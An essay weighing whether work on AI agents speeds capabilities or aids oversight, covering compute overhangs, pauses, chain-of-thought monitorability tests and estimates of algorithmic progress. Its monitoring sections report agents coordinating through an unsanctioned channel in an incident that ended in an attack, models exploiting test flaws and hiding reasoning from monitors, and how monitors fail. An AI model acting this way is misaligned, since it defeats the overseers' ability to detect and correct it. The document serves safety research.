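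Christiano thought the sign of c depended on how easily a field could expand later. A neglected field can grow quickly when people want it to, so an early advance there mostly replaces one that somebody would soon have made. A field that already receives heavy investment has less room to catch up. He thought c was probably above zero for all software progress and for spending specific to machine learning, and well below zero for improvements in the quantity and quality of computing hardware. A chip factory takes years to build, so late spending can't quickly make up for a missing one.

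If AI companies bought every available graphics chip, they could train larger models the following year. But the next boost would have to wait for the manufacturer TSMC to produce more chips, and the one after that for new factories. Buying chips early, unlike making them, therefore uses up a stock, as early work on agents does. Christiano thought this applied to some extent to most AI investment in 2023. He considered it more important for agents than for making language models more efficient, so his argument gives less support to work on software efficiency in general.

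Even for agents, he only tentatively guessed that improvements were good on balance, and that guess relied partly on his separate argument that agents are a safer way to build powerful AI. He would hesitate to speed up progress on agents deliberately to improve safety, and he strongly discouraged anyone from taking up the work for that reason, because capability researchers were already looking for the same improvements.

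By 2023 Christiano thought that faster AI progress in general was harmful in expectation. This is consistent with the rule, since an average c of zero can never break even. But he thinks the world would have been safer if a larger research community had trained GPT-4 for $250 million in 2012, on a larger number of worse computers. Developers would have had little room left to raise spending, and further progress would have needed a great deal of labour. AI would also have been using a much larger share of the world's computers, leaving fewer to run extra copies. By 2023, however, society was working much harder to understand and adapt to the AI it already had, so time in the present had become more valuable. The industry was also on course to scale up by another five orders of magnitude (OOM).

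### Practice, danger and money

People who build agents now also get better at building them. A commenter on Christiano's post argued that neglecting agents would leave more to gain from them later, but that developers would then need longer to gain it. The commenter added that stronger models would help developers learn faster what works, which partly answers the objection. Christiano had considered a more general version of it, in which progress builds momentum. He thought that theoretical analysis and the previous ten years of AI were both evidence against it, but he did not set out the analysis and admitted that the question was not straightforward.

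Practice lowers c only where skill takes a long time to acquire. A developer can write a better prompt or tool in days, so a company that starts late can soon catch up. But learning how to train a model for tasks that last weeks may take several attempts, each with a new model. Such early practice probably speeds up later work, and Christiano himself allowed that some of the work takes time that money can't shorten.

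Another commenter, partly persuaded by the post, pointed out that it assumes the next big jump in capabilities won't be catastrophic. If it is, no time is regained later. If p is the probability of such a catastrophe, later time must be worth more than 1/(c × (1 − p)). With c at 0.5, a 10% chance of catastrophe raises the threshold from 2 to about 2.2, which turns Christiano's break-even case into a loss. The models that followed GPT-4 caused no such catastrophe, so the assumption held for the agents he was discussing. Using the argument today requires making the same assumption about much stronger systems.

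Christiano thought his case would be stronger if the right agent design could already make existing models transformative. It would then be most important to notice this, slow down progress beyond GPT-4, and get useful work out of relatively safe models. This argument depends on people slowing down once they notice, but they might invest more instead, which is the main way early progress on agents could backfire.

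He accepted that better agents would draw money into AI as a whole and shorten the time available to prepare. But he thought the effect was limited, because the people most eager to scale up were already scaling fast enough to run short of chips and trained scientists, and because money that arrives early makes later growth harder. The last point holds if the money buys existing chips or pays for software. But if it leads manufacturers to build factories years sooner, it speeds up the kind of progress for which Christiano put c well below zero.

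### Whether a pause builds an overhang

A pause in AI development is the reverse of Christiano's trade. Suppose a pause delays progress by one day and developers later make up a share c of that day. Powerful AI still arrives 1 − c days later than it would have, but c days of the more valuable later time are lost. The pause does net harm only if v is greater than 1/c, which is also the condition for speeding up to do net good.

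Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* gives the usual objection to a six-month pause, that hardware would keep improving and progress would jump when the pause ended. *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, written in August 2023, says that people making this argument often don't make clear whether they think an overhang makes a pause harmful or only less helpful than it looks. A pause is less helpful if c is above zero, but it is harmful only if developers catch up on much of the delay and later time is worth much more than present time. A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* described the case in between, where progress partly catches up, so powerful AI comes later but the critical period is shorter.

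AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* breaks the dispute down into questions about a cap on training compute, the policy most likely to create an overhang. One question is whether a developer who stops making larger training runs and later resumes will return to the old trend (c = 1) or continue at the old rate from where it stopped (c = 0). AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere between the two. It would help to know how much weaker than GPT-4 a model trained with the same compute in 2018 would have been, and whether a leading developer that wanted to use 10^28 FLOP could do so at once without wasting most of it.

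AI Impacts gives reasons to expect that AI progress would not fully catch up after a pause. A developer's 10^28 FLOP training run would go better if it had done a 10^27 FLOP run a year earlier. AI progress also speeds up further progress, because better models accelerate research, earn revenue, attract investors and talented staff, and help to produce training data. A pause interrupts all of this. AI Impacts judges that this feedback speeds up progress on balance, although frightening capabilities could lead governments or companies to hold back. The value of practice therefore weakens both Christiano's case for early work and the case against pausing.

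The danger of an overhang also depends on how a pause ends. An overhang does no harm while a cap holds and nobody can evade it. It becomes dangerous if the cap disappears suddenly, for example because it expires, a court strikes it down, or a government repeals it after a rival country makes an alarming advance. AI Impacts therefore advises governments to plan for the end of a cap, for example by raising it gradually or replacing it with safety audits of training runs. It says the worry clearly doesn't apply to some other ways of slowing AI, such as limiting the spread of ideas or making computation more expensive.

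The historical evidence for overhangs is thin. Jeffrey Heninger (2023) answered "No" to the question in his title, *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* He searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for a steady trend, a pause, and then a rapid return to the trend, and also considered technologies that governments had banned and later fully allowed. The closest case he found was the land speed record. A later comment under his post reported that the total tonnage of the US navy, and perhaps the Italian one, seemed to show an overhang between the world wars, while the other great powers' navies did not. The lack of clear examples is only weak evidence against an overhang in AI, because a real test needs an outside force to stop a technology while its main input keeps growing, and AI Impacts doubted that any close parallel exists.

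The possible size of the jump depends on how much hardware accumulates during the pause. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size is growing 3.4-fold a year, or 39-fold over three years, from making many more chips as well as better ones. A commenter on the August 2023 essay expected three new generations of Nvidia chips in three years, each four times as good as the last, so that a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much compute. That looks too high, because it counts only better chips and still exceeds Epoch AI's figure.

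At Epoch's rate, hardware would not quite double (less than 0.3 OOM) during a six-month pause, but would grow about 450-fold (2.7 OOM) during the five-year ban that Heninger uses as his example. However, chipmakers are expanding this fast because AI keeps improving and customers want more of it. If models stopped improving for five years, chipmakers would probably build much less. A short pause therefore creates only a small hardware overhang, while a long one could create a large overhang if customers kept buying chips to run existing models.

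### How much of the overhang is left

Steve Newman argues that an overhang has driven the AI boom. In *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), on his blog Second Thoughts, he compares AI to the World Wide Web, which spread quickly because homes and offices already had computers, modems and telephone lines. Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, chipmakers were already producing close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch their factories to new designs. Vast amounts of text were already digital, and most office work had moved to computers, where software could take it over.

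Newman writes that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022. He also reports that capacity doubles every seven months. At that rate, it would have grown only about 170-fold by May 2026, the date of his essay, so either growth was much faster at first or the larger figure is too high. By either figure, the industry has used up much of the spare manufacturing capacity that existed in 2022.

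Prices also suggest that little computing power is now idle. Rents for Nvidia's four-year-old H100 chips had been falling, but Newman reports that they have begun to soar. *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (Albergotti, 2026) reported in April that leading AI companies feared they had bought too little compute, only months after talk of a bubble. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, roughly three times as fast as supply. Its demand figures are rough because they rely on proxies such as Google's token counts and don't show the size of the models that produced the tokens.

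Because chips are in short supply, a developer who suddenly wanted ten times as much compute today would have to outbid other users for most of it. A pause could still lead to an overhang, because chips that serve customers during a cap on training could train a much larger model once the cap ended.

Agents have changed even more since Christiano wrote. Newman thinks most current progress comes from two areas, general-purpose models and harnesses such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and that coding agents may be the most important technology right now. By Christiano's reasoning, c falls as a field attracts money, and agents are no longer neglected, so extra work on coding agents in 2026 should give back much less time than in 2023, and perhaps none. More may remain to be found in kinds of office work for which few people have built good agents.

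Newman expects the remaining overhang to run down over the next few years. The conventional forecast is that AI will use most of the world's advanced chip manufacturing by 2030, and growth in computing capacity will then have to slow. One analyst he cites expects AI to take most of the world's memory chip production this year and 69% of it next year. Christiano meant this kind of slowdown when he referred to getting time back. Newman adds that AI may offset the slowdown over the same period by designing more efficient chips, generating training data and speeding up research.

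Even then, progress would be slower than if automated researchers had arrived while the spare capacity of 2022 was still unused. But the boom is also paying for new factories, which will add to the supply of chips for years. If automated research arrives before 2030, the loss of spare capacity probably matters more, because much of the growth until then comes from shifting existing chip production to AI. If it arrives much later, the new factories could speed up progress by more than the loss of spare capacity slows it.

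## The case that agents built from readable steps are easier to oversee

Christiano estimated that early work gives back only as much time as it takes, so his tentative support for better agents also depended on a second argument. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, he claimed that at a fixed level of capability, people are safer the more they rely on language model agents instead of larger language models. Suppose two systems do a programmer's job equally well. One is a very strong model that goes almost directly from the request to the finished program. The other is a weaker model in a scaffold that makes it write a plan, carry out each part and check the results. Christiano preferred the second because people can understand its parts and the messages that pass between them.

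### Reasons to prefer the weaker model

The best-known agent in 2023 was AutoGPT, a scaffold that repeatedly prompted a language model for the next step towards a user's goal. The model was trained on human writing and ratings, so it tended to propose steps that a person who understood the goal would approve of. Christiano thought even the models of the time would avoid a sub-plan that people would find unacceptable. Splitting a task into simpler ones also makes it easier to tell what the whole system is doing and gives people more opportunities to intervene.

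Christiano's next reason is that nobody had trained AutoGPT end to end. In end-to-end training, a developer adjusts a model according to the result of a whole task, regardless of the steps it took. The developer needs a way to measure that result, such as the number of tests a program passes, and the model may learn to raise the measure without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. AutoGPT had no such measure to exploit. He thought agents of this type might become as useful as people before any serious reward hacking appeared.

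He also worried about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training only because doing so serves some other aim. He thought the danger grew with the complexity of the model that developers optimize end to end. With a better scaffold, a weaker model can reach the same capability, and people design the interfaces between the scaffold's parts, so he expected hidden aims to be much less likely. This is the hardest of his reasons to test, because a model that hid its aims well would look the same as one with no hidden aims.

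In *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, Finnveden argued that AI that gets its results from many weak thoughts has a similar advantage. He expected few of those thoughts to contain a leap that a person couldn't have made, so people should be able to follow them. He called such AI "more alignable at a fixed level of productivity". He made an exception for subjects in which AI is far ahead of people, where its reasoning may be hard to follow even one word at a time. He also expected much stronger AI to arrive soon afterwards, so the benefit matters only if people use the weaker systems to gain time or make progress on alignment.

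In a later comment, Finnveden suggested measuring danger by how much computation a model does before it produces something a person can read, and how much it does before it gets feedback. A model with 1.1 × 10^13 parameters, the size in his lower bound, uses about 2 × 10^13 FLOP per token. If it writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses 2 × 10^18 FLOP in total but never more than 2 × 10^13 between one readable token and the next. He thought that increasing total computation adds much more usefulness relative to the danger than increasing the computation between readable points.

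Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini had made a similar case in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* (2023). In a comment on Christiano's post, Goldstein summarized it as an argument that language model agents are a particularly safe route to artificial general intelligence. Since about 2015, Christiano had seen agents as the most plausible way to get from AI weaker than people to trustworthy AI stronger than people. An agent that thinks for a long time can judge a faster model's answers, and a developer can train the faster model on those judgements.

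### Habryka's reply

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied in the comments. He agreed that sharing information about what models can do was probably good overall, but he thought Christiano's safety argument applied only to a narrow type of agent that barely existed. He said that AutoGPT did not work and that he knew of no fair test in which splitting a task among sub-processes did better than a good prompt. He also doubted that models trained on human ratings were simply carrying out a task that people could understand, because they seemed to him to pursue a messy mixture of objectives, including flattering the user. When he programmed with Codex, OpenAI's coding model, it mostly solved each problem in one go, faster than he could type and in a way that seemed alien to him.

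His main objection was that developers would later train agents by reinforcement learning in complicated, game-like environments. He expected this because he thought it was the fastest way to get long-term planning. Training on human ratings already favoured short responses, which encouraged models to plan internally instead of in writing. The agents developers built this way would still be language model agents, but they would not be easy to audit or align. He considered this one of the worst ways for AI to develop, so he asked Christiano to say that he supported only agents that divide tasks into readable parts and avoid reinforcement learning on long, complicated tasks.

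Christiano edited the post to clarify that he meant knowledge that helps people build better scaffolds, which he thought would help little with optimizing agents end to end. But he disagreed about the trend. Models did much better when they could think for a while, and they thought by writing one sentence after another, as a person would. He believed they had learned this almost entirely from human writing and little from reinforcement learning.

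Another commenter cited Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, as a clear case of scaffolding helping. Its developers had removed parts of the scaffold one at a time and found that they mattered. The commenter accepted that end-to-end training could produce a better player, but expected somebody to build a passable scaffold first because training was expensive. Habryka called Voyager a good example, but suspected that if OpenAI wanted to solve the problem, it would use a lot of reinforcement learning and a much simpler scaffold that contributed little.

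### The predictions three years later

The table compares both men's predictions with how developers have built agents since, up to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Habryka said he wasn't very confident in his prediction of more end-to-end training, and he declined to bet on the readability of code.

| Prediction in 2023 | Made by | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| The gap between answering at once and using chain of thought, tools or decomposition will keep growing | Christiano | Right for the first reasoning models, unclear for Astra |
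| A 50% chance that splitting a task among workers who see only their own part helps about as much as chain of thought | Christiano | Unsettled |
| Models trained end to end will still reason in steps that look comprehensible and use tools as people do | Christiano | Mostly right |
| End-to-end training will make only a marginal difference | Christiano | Wrong |
| Developers will do more end-to-end training, and it will make a big difference | Habryka | Right |
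| Chain of thought will become less faithful as models improve | Habryka | Wrong at first, but Astra's reveals less than its predecessor's |
| Internal reasoning will take over from chain of thought | Habryka | Not yet, though models can do more without writing |
| With more end-to-end training, agents will write less readable code for sub-problems | Habryka | No good measurement |

Habryka was right about training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company uses reinforcement learning to teach its reasoning models to write a long chain of thought, try different strategies and notice mistakes. Finnveden had hoped that developers would do little end-to-end training of models that think at length, partly because it is expensive. He later wrote that OpenAI's o3 probably went against both hopes. He still thought the reasoning might stay readable, and that people could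 reward a recommendation when they judged the argument for it to be good, without waiting to see whether it worked.

But training by results has so far produced agents much like those Christiano expected. They write out their reasoning in something close to English and call tools through a harness. Habryka's forecast that scaffolds would become unimportant hasn't clearly come true either, since Newman still counts harnesses as one of the two main sources of current progress.

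The gap in the first row is hard to judge because Astra has become much better at working without written reasoning. OpenAI reports that tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest a roughly tenfold increase in the length of task it can do this way. The gap would have kept growing only if Astra's ability with written reasoning had improved even faster. Christiano anticipated part of this, since he expected chain of thought to become less faithful on questions of any fixed difficulty as models learned to answer them immediately.

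Some of Astra's reasoning also happens where nobody can read it. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, reported that OpenAI had built part of Astra as a looped Transformer. A Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, passes each token once through a stack of layers. A looped Transformer passes it through the same block of layers several times, producing no text between passes. Studies have found that this can match an ordinary Transformer's performance with 50% to 90% less computing power, which is the kind of gain that research on software efficiency aims for.

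Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning readable. Several critics worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that even if OpenAI went no further, others might, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard.

### How much written reasoning reveals

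The best statement of why people might be able to monitor these models is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, among others. They propose that a second AI system read a model's chain of thought and flag anything suspicious, so that the developer can block an action or look at it more closely.

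Their main argument is that an ordinary Transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory for any long enough series of dependent steps. Within one pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so the model can carry a result back to the earlier layers only by writing it down as a token and reading it in again. Current models have also learned from human text to use words in roughly their normal meanings. Models tend to write out reasoning even when they don't need to, which lets a monitor catch some misbehaviour on easier tasks. When models exploit a flaw in a test, they often write that they are doing so, with phrases such as "Let's hack".

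Korbak and colleagues warn that a model might write down only the harmless part of its reasoning, and that some dangerous actions may not need much reasoning at all. They also note that outcome-based training has one advantage over training on human ratings. If a developer rewards only the final answer, nothing directly pushes the model to make its reasoning look good, so the reasoning may contain intentions that the model has learned to keep out of its answers. This qualifies Habryka's worry about end-to-end training, because such training can leave the chain of thought more revealing than the answer.

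Early measurements of how faithfully reasoning models explain their answers were encouraging. *Lie to Me* (2026), itself a study of this question, describes a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than similar models without reasoning training, although the comparison used only one type of hint on one set of exam questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used ordinary questions with no planted hints. Among other things, it checked whether a model gave the same answer to two contradictory questions and justified each answer differently. Reasoning models did better than others but were still not entirely faithful.

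Researchers have since moved from faithfulness to monitorability, which is whether a monitor can correctly predict something about a model's behaviour. The two can differ, because a model can accurately describe part of its reasoning but omit the factor that mattered. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two easily applied measures of whether a reader can follow the reasoning and whether it covers what led to the answer. Several leading models scored well on both, but the measures don't test a model that is trying to mislead its readers.

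A more direct test adds a hint to a problem and checks whether the monitor notices its influence. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) scores the monitor as follows:

monitorability score = share of hinted successes that the monitor attributes to the hint ÷ smallest share that the hint must have caused

Suppose a model solves a problem in 40 of 100 attempts without the hint and 80 of 100 with it. The hint must have caused at least half of the 80 successes. If the monitor attributes 20 of the 80 to the hint, or a quarter, the score is 0.5. A monitor that attributed every success to the hint would get the maximum score of 1, so the score doesn't measure false alarms.

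A model can change how it writes without becoming harder to monitor. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) found that DiffusionGemma, a variant of Google's Gemma that works on many tokens at once instead of writing them in order, was about as easy to monitor as the ordinary version. Its chains of thought were shorter, although longer ones generally reveal more. However, *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) challenges the working-memory argument where it is strongest, on tasks that a model can't do without writing. The paper treats necessity as a matter of degree, since a model may need to write out some of its reasoning for a task but not all of it.

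Monitoring has also been tested outside the laboratory. METR reported in August 2026 that many OpenAI agents had coordinated through an unsanctioned channel. The incident ended in an attack on the company Hugging Face, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the only ways to learn what had happened. The readable reasoning clearly helped the investigators, but it had not led anyone to stop the agents in time.

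### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI tested Astra by giving it tasks and asking a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, what Astra had done. In some tests this monitor saw only the chain of thought, in some it saw only actions and outputs, and in others it saw everything. The tasks covered hints that might change an answer, problems that can be solved in only a few ways, and behaviour OpenAI could check independently, such as cheating on a coding task. The scores depend on both how many true cases the monitor catches and how many innocent ones it leaves alone, so a monitor can't score well by flagging everything.

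Monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning. Monitors that saw everything also did worse. Monitors that saw only actions did better, but some of that improvement came from flaws in the tests. OpenAI traces most of the decline to shorter chains of thought, which often left out the evidence a monitor needed and were sometimes empty. When Astra's chains of thought were longer, most of the difference disappeared.

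It remained in two sets of tasks, one on destructive actions and one on health questions in which the prompt included a patient's opinion. On the health questions, the opinion changed Astra's answers, but the chain of thought contained what looked like an independent reason for them. More text would not help a monitor much in those cases. OpenAI does not treat this as proof of deliberate concealment.

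The largest change was in how well the model could control its chain of thought. OpenAI gave models questions and told them how to write their reasoning, for example in lowercase letters only. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol managed it in 16.1% of cases, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%. Writing in lowercase is harmless, but a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to shape it for other purposes, which would make the text less trustworthy as evidence.

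This control increased during reinforcement learning, unlike in earlier models. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the content of the reasoning, and quite confident that the new architecture is not the cause. The increase accompanied Astra's greater ability to work without writing. If OpenAI is right, the problem is closer to what Habryka expected from training than to what critics of looping feared. But OpenAI is still investigating, and nobody outside the company can yet check its explanation.

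Some evidence makes the decline less worrying. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra escaped detection largely in tests that told it to try, and that it showed no sign of hiding reasoning that a task required. Astra also seemed better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol. On 54,218 simulated coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 serious actions by Astra and 73 by Sol. But OpenAI also found that monitors with full access catch less of what Astra does, so part of the difference may be actions the monitor missed. OpenAI says it will not accept further loss of monitoring beyond some limit without new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it has not published the limit.

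### Scaffolds and measured safety

These results concern the model's reasoning, but Christiano's claim was also about the structure around the model. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and in each of three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers in total. The benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, flattery and whether a model refuses the right requests.

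In the first scaffold, called ReAct, the model alternates between thinking and using simple tools. The second adds a critic, a copy of the same model that reviews the answer and may prompt one revision. The third, map-reduce, splits the question into sub-questions, sends each to a worker that receives nothing else, and combines the results.

| Setup | Safe answers, all benchmarks | Change from direct use |
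|---|---|---|
| Direct use | 75.9% | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 points |
| With a critic | 75.0% | −0.8 points |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 points |

The first two changes are too small to matter in practice. Map-reduce did worse largely because most of its workers never saw the answer options. When Gringras restored the options on a subset of questions, four of five models recovered 40% to 91% of what they had lost, and the fifth recovered nothing. Much of the drop therefore came from faulty measurement or information that wasn't passed on, and is weak evidence about what the models were inclined to do. Changing questions from multiple choice to open answers moved the safety scores by about 5 to 20 points, though the two formats also used different scoring methods.

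The effects behind these averages also varied widely by model and by task. On the same flattery questions, map-reduce lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8. The critic raised truthfulness from 83.5% to 87.6%. But on bias questions where the passage contained the answer, it cut accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9%, so a reviewer that looks for bias can apparently cause a model to abandon a correct answer.

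Christiano liked decomposition because each part is simple enough to understand. Map-reduce also has simple parts, but it was the only one of the three scaffolds that did clear harm, because a worker that sees little of the task can't judge what the task requires. A person who checks one step at a time would have the same problem. Similarly, Finnveden noted that a supervisor may not be able to assess a step in the middle of long reasoning without reading the earlier steps.

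Gringras did not test the central claim or set out to. He kept the model fixed and changed the scaffold, so the scaffolded system may be more or less capable than the model alone. A test of Christiano's claim would compare a weak model in a good scaffold with a strong model alone that performs equally well on the same work, measuring how often each misbehaves and how often monitors notice. It would also need long tasks in which a model has something to gain by misbehaving, which questions about bias and flattery don't provide. Gringras does cite some evidence that design can help. Rosser and Foerster searched automatically for multi-agent scaffolds that behave safely and reported a 79.4% improvement.

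### Which scaffolds and training keep the benefit

The argument is most convincing when the scaffold is built around an existing model that still has to write out its reasoning to do the task, and a monitor can read the full record of its thoughts and actions. People can then add steps without training the model to produce them. The benefit shrinks as the model improves, since a task that once took a page of written reasoning may later take none. The argument also assumes a fixed level of capability, so that a better scaffold allows developers to use a weaker model. But developers who build a better scaffold will usually put the strongest available model in it, which makes the system more capable without making the model inside it any weaker.

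Training can remove the benefit in several ways. In 2023, Habryka pointed to pressure for short responses, and in 2025 Korbak and colleagues warned that penalizing long reasoning could make models skip important steps. OpenAI has not said that it penalized length in Astra, but shorter reasoning was the main reason monitors did worse. Grading the reasoning is also risky because a model can learn to make it look acceptable. Even grading only how good the final answer looks may change the reasoning, since the same parameters produce both.

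This complicates the remedy that Christiano and Finnveden preferred. Both wanted developers to reward a proposed action based on an overseer's judgment of it rather than on its results, which avoids teaching a model to pursue results by any means. But if the overseer also grades the chain of thought, the model has a reason to make its reasoning look better. Korbak and colleagues think such supervision might still be worthwhile if it made models reason in much safer ways. A developer could instead grade only the actions, though this would still put some indirect pressure on the reasoning.

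Leaving a model's reasoning alone during training may not be enough to keep it monitorable. Astra gained control over its chain of thought during reinforcement learning, even though OpenAI believes it put little direct pressure on that reasoning. By contrast, *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can make a model's written reasoning easier to monitor without anyone aiming for that. Both could be true if the effect depends on the stage of training or the tasks. Until this is known, developers can measure monitorability during training and return to an earlier version of the model if it falls, as Korbak and colleagues suggest.

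Competition makes it harder for developers to keep reasoning readable. Christiano himself guessed that human-level AI that relied on chain of thought would not be competitive enough, and expected developers to distil its results back into the model. Written reasoning uses inference compute, so shortening it or moving it into a loop inside the model saves money but leaves less for a monitor to read. So although research on better scaffolds for existing models can make AI easier to oversee, research on cheaper reasoning will often make oversight harder.

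## The case that the work mainly speeds up capabilities

Most supporters of scaffolding work accept that it makes capable AI arrive sooner, and critics think this is its main effect. Critics see the speedup as certain, whereas the benefits depend on inference staying expensive and reasoning staying readable. They also expect successful work to attract investment, spread dangerous capabilities and give AI systems a better starting point for improving themselves.

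### Less time to prepare

Better software brings forward harmful capabilities along with useful ones. A scaffold that helps an agent find and fix a flaw in a program also helps it find and exploit one. Preparing for the harmful ones often takes a minimum amount of time, however much AI helps. A parliament needs months to pass a law, and a power company may need years to replace insecure equipment. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that regulators and legal systems might lag behind accelerating AI, and that sudden gains would leave less time for safeguards. By September 2026, several leaders of AI laboratories were asking for a slower pace.

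The time lost to any one discovery depends on how fast compute and software efficiency are already growing. Suppose developers increase training compute 4.5-fold a year, roughly the long-run rate, and software efficiency triples each year. Effective compute, the product of the two, then grows 13.5-fold a year. A discovery that doubles software efficiency brings every later milestone forward by ln 2 / ln 13.5 years, or about three months. Software progress as a whole brings milestones forward by much more. Without it, a hundredfold increase in effective compute would take 3.1 years instead of 1.8.

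Christiano guesses that about half of those three months would be regained later, when time may be worth more. But time regained later doesn't help people who have to finish their preparations before the first dangerous systems arrive.

### How fast software improves

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which analyzed models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed to pretrain a model to a given performance halved about every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is a 2.7-fold improvement a year (1.8 to 6.3).

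Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got a higher figure from newer data. They used scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, and assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the software. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way. It averaged 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

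Ho and colleagues' range is wide, from 1 to 50, mostly because k is so uncertain. All the data for k came from three families of Llama models, with four models in each. The first two families gave estimates of 5-fold and 4-fold, and Llama 3.1 gave 20-fold. When k is low, extra compute explains less of the improvement, so the method credits more of it to software. Ho and colleagues trust the Llama 3.1 result less than the others but had no strong reason to leave it out.

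The highest estimate is for catch-up progress, the rate at which the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, put it at 16- to 60-fold a year in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The analysis fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that used training compute most efficiently, and it includes gains from post-training, the training done after pretraining. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up progress. But MIRI's figure may partly reflect models that developers had tuned to popular benchmarks, or that used more inference compute to reach the same score.

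A developer who is catching up knows what is possible and can often copy others' methods, while the leader has to discover each improvement. So the catch-up estimate is more relevant to how fast capabilities spread, and the lower estimates to how soon new ones appear.

Progress has also been uneven. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the gains at 2023 compute levels, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the move to the Transformer, and most of the rest to a better balance between model size and data. Small training runs gained much less. At 10^16 FLOP, software may have improved only 20-fold in ten years, while hardware improved 32-fold. But a run of that size is tiny, taking one H100 chip about ten seconds.

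Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that software progress is very fast, but that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It adds that most of the improvement may come from better data rather than better algorithms.

### Money and people

Useful products also attract investment. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which more capable AI earns more money, which buys chips and data that make AI more capable. The loop can run within a single company, and they think this is obviously already happening. Leading developers' staff grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025.

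Developers still fund most of their spending with outside investment, so an impressive agent can increase spending long before it makes a profit. Customers may also be willing to pay high prices. By October 2025, OpenAI was charging ten times as much for access to the versions of its models that used the most inference compute.

Ord's argument about running costs implies that expensive inference weakens this loop, because serving customers takes up more of the revenue and leaves less for the next training run. Spending also faces opposition from outside the industry. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

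### Wider access

Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of such savings. The access effect makes a given level of performance cheaper to reach, and the performance effect lets a given budget buy better performance.

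In one thought experiment, a large developer, a mid-sized company and an individual each have a fixed training budget. At first, none of them can train a model with a particular dangerous capability. As efficiency improves, the large developer becomes able to train one, then the company, and eventually the individual. By then, the large developer has a much more capable model.

How soon a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million depends on the rate of software progress, which is disputed, and on how quickly computing power gets cheaper. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years.

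| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for $100 million to become $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | about 3-fold | 3.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues | about 6-fold (1 to 50) | 2.2 years (1.1 to 13) |
| MIRI, catch-up only | 16- to 60-fold | 1.0 to 1.5 years |

Smaller developers get these savings only if they know the methods. Pilz and colleagues observe that leading companies now publish much less, so their improvements spread through leaks, through employees who change jobs, and through other people making the same discovery. A researcher who publishes an efficient method removes the delay this causes and can't restore it. Pilz and colleagues call the release of a model's parameters irreversible, and the same is true of publishing a paper or a scaffold's code.

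Wider access matters even if the leading developers are careful. If they withheld a new model because they could not control it, efficiency improvements would still let others build a similar one later. Pilz and colleagues warn that this would also undermine a voluntary pause, which works best while few developers have the capability.

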